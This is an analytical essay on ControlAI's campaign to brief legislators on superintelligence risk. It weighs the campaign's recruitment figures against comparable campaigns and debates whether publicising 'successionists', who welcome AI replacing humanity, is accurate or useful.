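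Leahy attributes politicians' inaction to nobody having told them about superintelligence, rather than to disagreement with him. Successionists play no part in this explanation either. He said that over 90% of the people he speaks to in and around Congress have never heard of superintelligence or have only heard the word. He estimated that more than 80% leave a half-hour meeting worried and asking what to do.

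### What the campaign's figures can show

By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Since starting sixteen months earlier with no contacts in Parliament, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working full time on the campaign. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. Abroad, its staff had briefed 18 members of the US Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices, and one employee had met 100 lawmakers in Canada.

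lgonza and the co-author compared the British effort with eight other campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political setting. They collected figures on how many supporters each campaign had won, how long it took, how many staff it used and what advantages it began with. They conclude that ControlAI's speed of recruitment is "at or near the top". Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

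Their conclusion depends on who is counted. The table uses their figures for ControlAI and the three campaigns easiest to compare with it. Zero Hour seeks support for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge sought a referendum on the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask sought a climate change law.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
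| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI's total includes members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs, it has recruited supporters at about the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. It had a harder start, because most people already knew about climate change and the European Union when those campaigns began, while few politicians had thought about superintelligence. The Big Ask also counted signatures on an early day motion, which formally records an MP's support but commits them to very little. ControlAI's result is impressive for three people with an unfamiliar cause, but its campaign is not clearly the fastest.

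The figures also cannot show that naming successionists persuaded anybody. The politicians were briefed about extinction risk and then signed a statement that does not mention successionists. Some briefers may have brought up Page or Sutton, but the study does not record which politicians heard about them. It compares whole campaigns, which differ in their causes, staff and methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of one argument. ControlAI could measure that effect by giving similar politicians two versions of the same briefing, only one of which discusses successionists, and comparing how many sign after each.

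## Is the description accurate, and does publicising it help?

Neither Leahy nor ControlAI seems to have set out a full argument for telling the public about successionists, which is unsurprising given how rarely ControlAI mentions them. Someone who wanted to make the case would need four claims:

1. Influential people welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.
2. Their belief helps to drive the race to build AGI.
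3. Campaigners describe the motives of the people building AI fairly.
4. Publicity weakens the belief or wins support for regulation.

Publicity could win support for regulation even if successionists had no effect on the AI race, because voters might be outraged anyway. But in that case, a campaign that won support by blaming successionists for the race would be misleading the people it persuaded.

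Few critics address ControlAI or Conjecture on either question. The direct criticism comes from readers of *The Compendium*, who commented on its tone and the gaps in its argument when it came out. The other critics below discuss successionism or ideological labels in general, so their objections apply to Leahy only if he does what they object to.

### Influential people welcome replacement

Sutton's statements and the applause at Faggella's "worthy successor" meeting show that some influential people do hold successionist views. It is harder to say how many. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record and goes to their parties, described two such people to Qureshi in June 2026. One man at a workshop complained that everybody there was worried about what would happen to humans, while he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge.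 The other, whom Sun calls very influential, suggested that people might end up in virtual reality headsets, watching personalised entertainment. When Sun asked whether that was the world we want, he said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

Qureshi's summary calls these views "successionist-lite", which seems fair. The first man wanted humans to lose power but not necessarily to die, and the second mostly sounds bored with humans. Sun does not think such views are common at the AI companies. A Wall Street Journal essay excerpted by Slashdot similarly calls being untroubled by humanity's replacement a "niche position" with "influential believers".

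The evidence that the view is spreading is weaker than it appears. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum, but it cites Samuel's article for Vox, so it adds little independent evidence. It also mentions Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that worships an AI "Godhead", but people who want to worship an AI presumably don't want it to replace them.

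### Their belief helps to drive the race

AI companies would have strong reasons to race even if there were no successionists. A company whose AI could do any job could sell it to almost every employer in the world. If the "dominance doctrine" is right, the winner could also become more powerful than any government. Companies fear their rivals too. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to stop Demis Hassabis of DeepMind from creating an "AGI dictatorship".

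Sun found mixed motives among the researchers. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Others think the technology is coming anyway, or want to secure their own future before AI creates a "permanent underclass". Only a few hope that machines will take charge. Fear of an underclass is an odd reason to build AGI, because building it helps create that underclass, but it makes sense for someone who thinks they cannot stop AGI.

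In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories.

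This is good evidence that many of the people building AI want humans to stay in control of it, but weaker evidence about what drives the race, because competitive pressure is a flattering explanation for continuing to build AI. Leahy called that explanation a "convenient excuse" in his 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute. The signatories were also self-selected, and we can't tell from their number how many colleagues disagreed. Even a successionist like Faggella could have signed, since he also has reasons to fear a reckless race.

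Leahy had said that a sincerely worried chief executive would plead with the government. Amodei moved some way towards doing so, although the signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself.

Ideology clearly mattered when the race began. In *TESCREAL*, Torres summarises a 2024 argument made with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They trace the race to a movement made up of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the name TESCREAL. Most of these are philosophies about using technology or reason to create a much better future.

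But an ideology can drive the race without being successionism. Justen quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, as saying in about 1998 that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". His reason was that "our fellow humans are screaming in pain" and superhuman intelligence would help them. In Leahy's terms, these were the hopes of a utopist, not a zealot. By 2010 Yudkowsky was much more worried about safety, yet he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks.

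The history of effective accelerationism also suggests that successionism has had limited influence. Guillaume Verdon calls himself a "post-humanist" and thinks that consciousness must move out of biological bodies to spread to the stars. Justen reports that Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen popularised watered-down versions of his philosophy. Fewer people use the label now than in 2024, but the movement's hostility to regulation, which did not depend on Verdon's views about biology, persists in what Justen calls the Tech Right. That group gained influence in the Trump administration.

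A few successionists could still matter by obstructing regulation. Sun thinks it is very hard to make progress on policy when influential people will not agree that humans should stay in control of their governments. This is plausible, though she did not name a policy that failed for this reason. She also thinks Silicon Valley's culture affects whether talented young people work on safety or on making AI more capable. If so, successionists might influence the race through the people they inspire, as well as through anything they build.

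### Campaigners describe builders' motives fairly

Leahy and colleagues announced *The Compendium* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, and asked for criticism. One reader objected to the prologue, which quoted the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing and added, "If you do nothing, evil triumphs, and that's it."

The reader thought this could mean that the people building AI are evil and "trying to cause harm on purpose", which seemed false. People who took it that way might think the authors didn't understand the situation and stop reading. The reader also wanted to change "machines of hateful competition" to "indifferent competition", because indifference is more likely than hatred and is enough to cause extinction.

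The authors replied that the adversarial tone of the prologue was "an explicit choice" and that the rest of the document contrasted with it. They said they would wait for more feedback to see whether it put people off. In defending the tone, they did not say that AI's builders intend harm.

Leahy's interview with the Future of Life Institute helps explain what he means by such language. He said of anyone who races to build AGI because others would do it less safely, "You are the bad guy." But he added that this person might be acting rationally, given their incentives, and called them an agent of Moloch, a name people in AI safety use for destructive competition that nobody wants. So he calls people bad because of what their actions will lead to, whatever they intend. Someone who reads only the prologue cannot know this, and most people use "evil" for those who mean to do harm.

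A strawman is a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack. The charge of using one mostly fails against *The Compendium*'s wording. Its summary calls the people who started the race "ideologically motivated" and says that AI would endanger us without malice, and Leahy said that the zealots are few. The charge would succeed against someone who combined the prologue with the remarks about zealots to claim that AI companies want everybody dead. Leahy's remarks to Everlast AI about transhumanists at the companies came closer to that claim.

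The successionists may have a better complaint than the companies. Leahy attributed the zealots' views to admiration for AI or contempt for humanity, but neither motive properly describes someone who would accept only a conscious and wise successor and would rather wait than build a bad one.

Other opponents of successionism have faced the same complaint. One writer on LessWrong imagined a "forest successionist" who wants to replace real forests with plastic plants because they could be even greener. A reader called this a strawman, since a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and described a better forest with trees the size of redwoods, more species and no mosquitoes. Another reader said that Faggella questions whether humans must be in charge without assuming that AIs will take their place. That defence is rather generous, since Faggella also talks of AI determining the future of life,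 but it shows why campaigners should quote successionists instead of guessing at their motives.

David Wood, a transhumanist and former technology executive, makes a related objection in *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine. He is criticising the label TESCREAL, not anything by ControlAI. He compares using the label to saying that all Christians deny evolution because some do. He accepts transhumanism, the T, but rejects longtermism, the L, which he defines as the belief that the needs of vast numbers of future people can outweigh those of people living now. His objection would apply to anyone who heard that an AI researcher was a transhumanist and concluded that he wanted humans gone.

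Wood lists successionism among the attitudes that should worry us, and does not object to criticism of it. But he defines it as automatically welcoming AI's takeover, whatever happens to humans, whether or not the AIs are conscious, and even if they destroy themselves and the planet. That definition leaves out Faggella, who insists on a worthy successor, so Wood uses a blunt label himself in an article that argues against them.

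Another, potentially more damaging comment on *The Compendium* came from a reader who had skimmed most of it. The reader said that it gave no detailed argument for why a godlike AI would cause human extinction, apart from comparing AI to a smarter species. The authors replied that several people, especially technical readers, had told them this part lacked detail, and that they were improving it. A reader who cannot see how an indifferent AI would kill everyone may find it easier to believe that the people building it mean harm.

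### Publicity weakens the belief or wins support for regulation

Knowing why people believe in successionism helps in judging whether publicity would weaken it. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposed an explanation in his October 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread, by analogy with genes. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but his essay is mostly about why it might catch on.

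His answer is that it relieves an uncomfortable conflict. Most people working to make AI more capable know the argument that humans would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own. They are helping to create such minds anyway, and hardly anyone wants to see themselves as a villain. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side of history, and believe, based on recent centuries, that technology makes life better.

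Successionism deals with all of this at once. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the people building it are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people assemble the belief from ideas that are already popular, such as that humans are cruel apes, that favouring our own species resembles racism, and that AIs are our children. Some of his examples fit badly. He quotes Andreessen's manifesto to illustrate a taste for power and conquest, but Andreessen says there that we will always be "the masters of technology", the opposite of handing the world to AI.

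If Kulveit is right, successionism may be more a result of the AI race than a cause of it. Someone who gave up the belief could still justify the same job in other ways, and Kulveit lists some popular ones: it is better if the good guys build AGI, safety work requires being close to the action, and the risk is not that high. Exposing successionism might therefore change how builders justify their work without affecting what they build. It could still do some good, because some troubled builders might resign without the comfort of that belief.

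Kulveit hopes that knowing about this process will act as a "weak antibody", because people who notice that a belief conveniently makes them heroes may stop and think. This is a reason to publicise the process to people who feel tempted by successionism, rather than to voters or members of parliament.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that people underrate how strongly such forces spread ideologies. But he thought the essay was probably a small step backwards, and called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He said someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and described this one as the AI safety side "developing a new weapon". He admitted that each side had psychologised the other before, though less cleverly. He would have preferred a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism,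 and only then an explanation of its appeal.

Kulveit answered that readers get confused without an example, though he accepted that he could have used several. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". This was only his impression, though campaigners might find it encouraging. It also supports Ngo's worry, because a method that weakens true and false beliefs alike would work just as well against the belief that AI could kill everyone.

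Opponents of AI already face attacks on their motives. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* claims that a bestselling book against superintelligence hides its writers' "deeply anti-human worldview" and that they do not care whether our species goes extinct. The article is not about ControlAI, but it shows how easily each side can accuse the other of being against humanity.

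Another commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argued that calling a belief convenient avoids the reasons people give for it. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that worrying about AI risk appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret, high-stakes knowledge. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. Kulveit replied that successionism does not help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and that almost no philosophers endorse it, so its spread needs some explanation. This is a good reason to study the psychology behind successionism, but it does not refute the arguments for it.

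One sympathiser, who pointed out that he did not work in AI, made an argument that Kulveit's theory does not address. He wrote that if the risk of extinction is large, humans will probably find a way to destroy themselves before long, with or without AI. He argued that a powerful AI would be better at surviving than we are, so building one gives intelligence its best chance of lasting in the solar system, and that the AI might be nice enough to preserve us too.

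Critics could answer him by denying that humanity is so likely to destroy itself without AI, or by denying that an AI surviving alone would be much of a consolation. Both answers require discussing his premises, which a campaign that only exposed successionists as people who want humans gone would never do.

Kulveit included some counter-arguments in an appendix. One is that successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might someday be good, then treat it as support for the kind likely to happen if nobody intervenes. Another is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery.

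A reader turned these counter-arguments into slogans, including "You can't take AI replacement back" and "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism", but after reading Ngo's comment felt bad about making ammunition. Someone else replied that survival means winning, which requires ammunition. They thought silence might work if successionism stayed repulsive to nearly everyone, but would not count on that while large podcasts were giving the idea a platform.

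Others worried that catchy slogans polarise people. One suggested building trustworthy institutions instead, arguing that bakers do not need to advertise that their bread contains no anthrax. Another asked which slogans polarise and whether anybody could measure it, and added that the people who most need persuading are those building AGI. Nobody in the exchange had measured polarisation, and ControlAI's recruitment figures do not show whether slogans cause it.

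The argument for publicising successionist views is strongest when they come from people like Sutton, who already reach a large audience. Ignoring him will not make him obscure, and critics can quote and answer him. The argument is weaker for an unnamed researcher's remark at a party, which might otherwise have reached nobody else.

Publicity might also have opposite effects inside and outside the industry. According to Sun, "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and people there admire start-ups that boast of doing something outrageous, such as automating all human labour. A denunciation from ControlAI might be good advertising for some of these start-ups. Sun also finds that many people outside the industry are angry about companies gambling with their jobs and lives without asking them. A story about an influential man who worries that "the monkeys" will stay in charge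 would fit that anger and could plausibly win support for regulation.

It could also make the anger more dangerous. Qureshi's account of the backlash mentions a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Neither Qureshi nor Sun links these attacks to anything said about successionists. But campaigners who blur the difference between the few people who welcome extinction and the thousands who are risking it would give angry people a false reason to hate the larger group.
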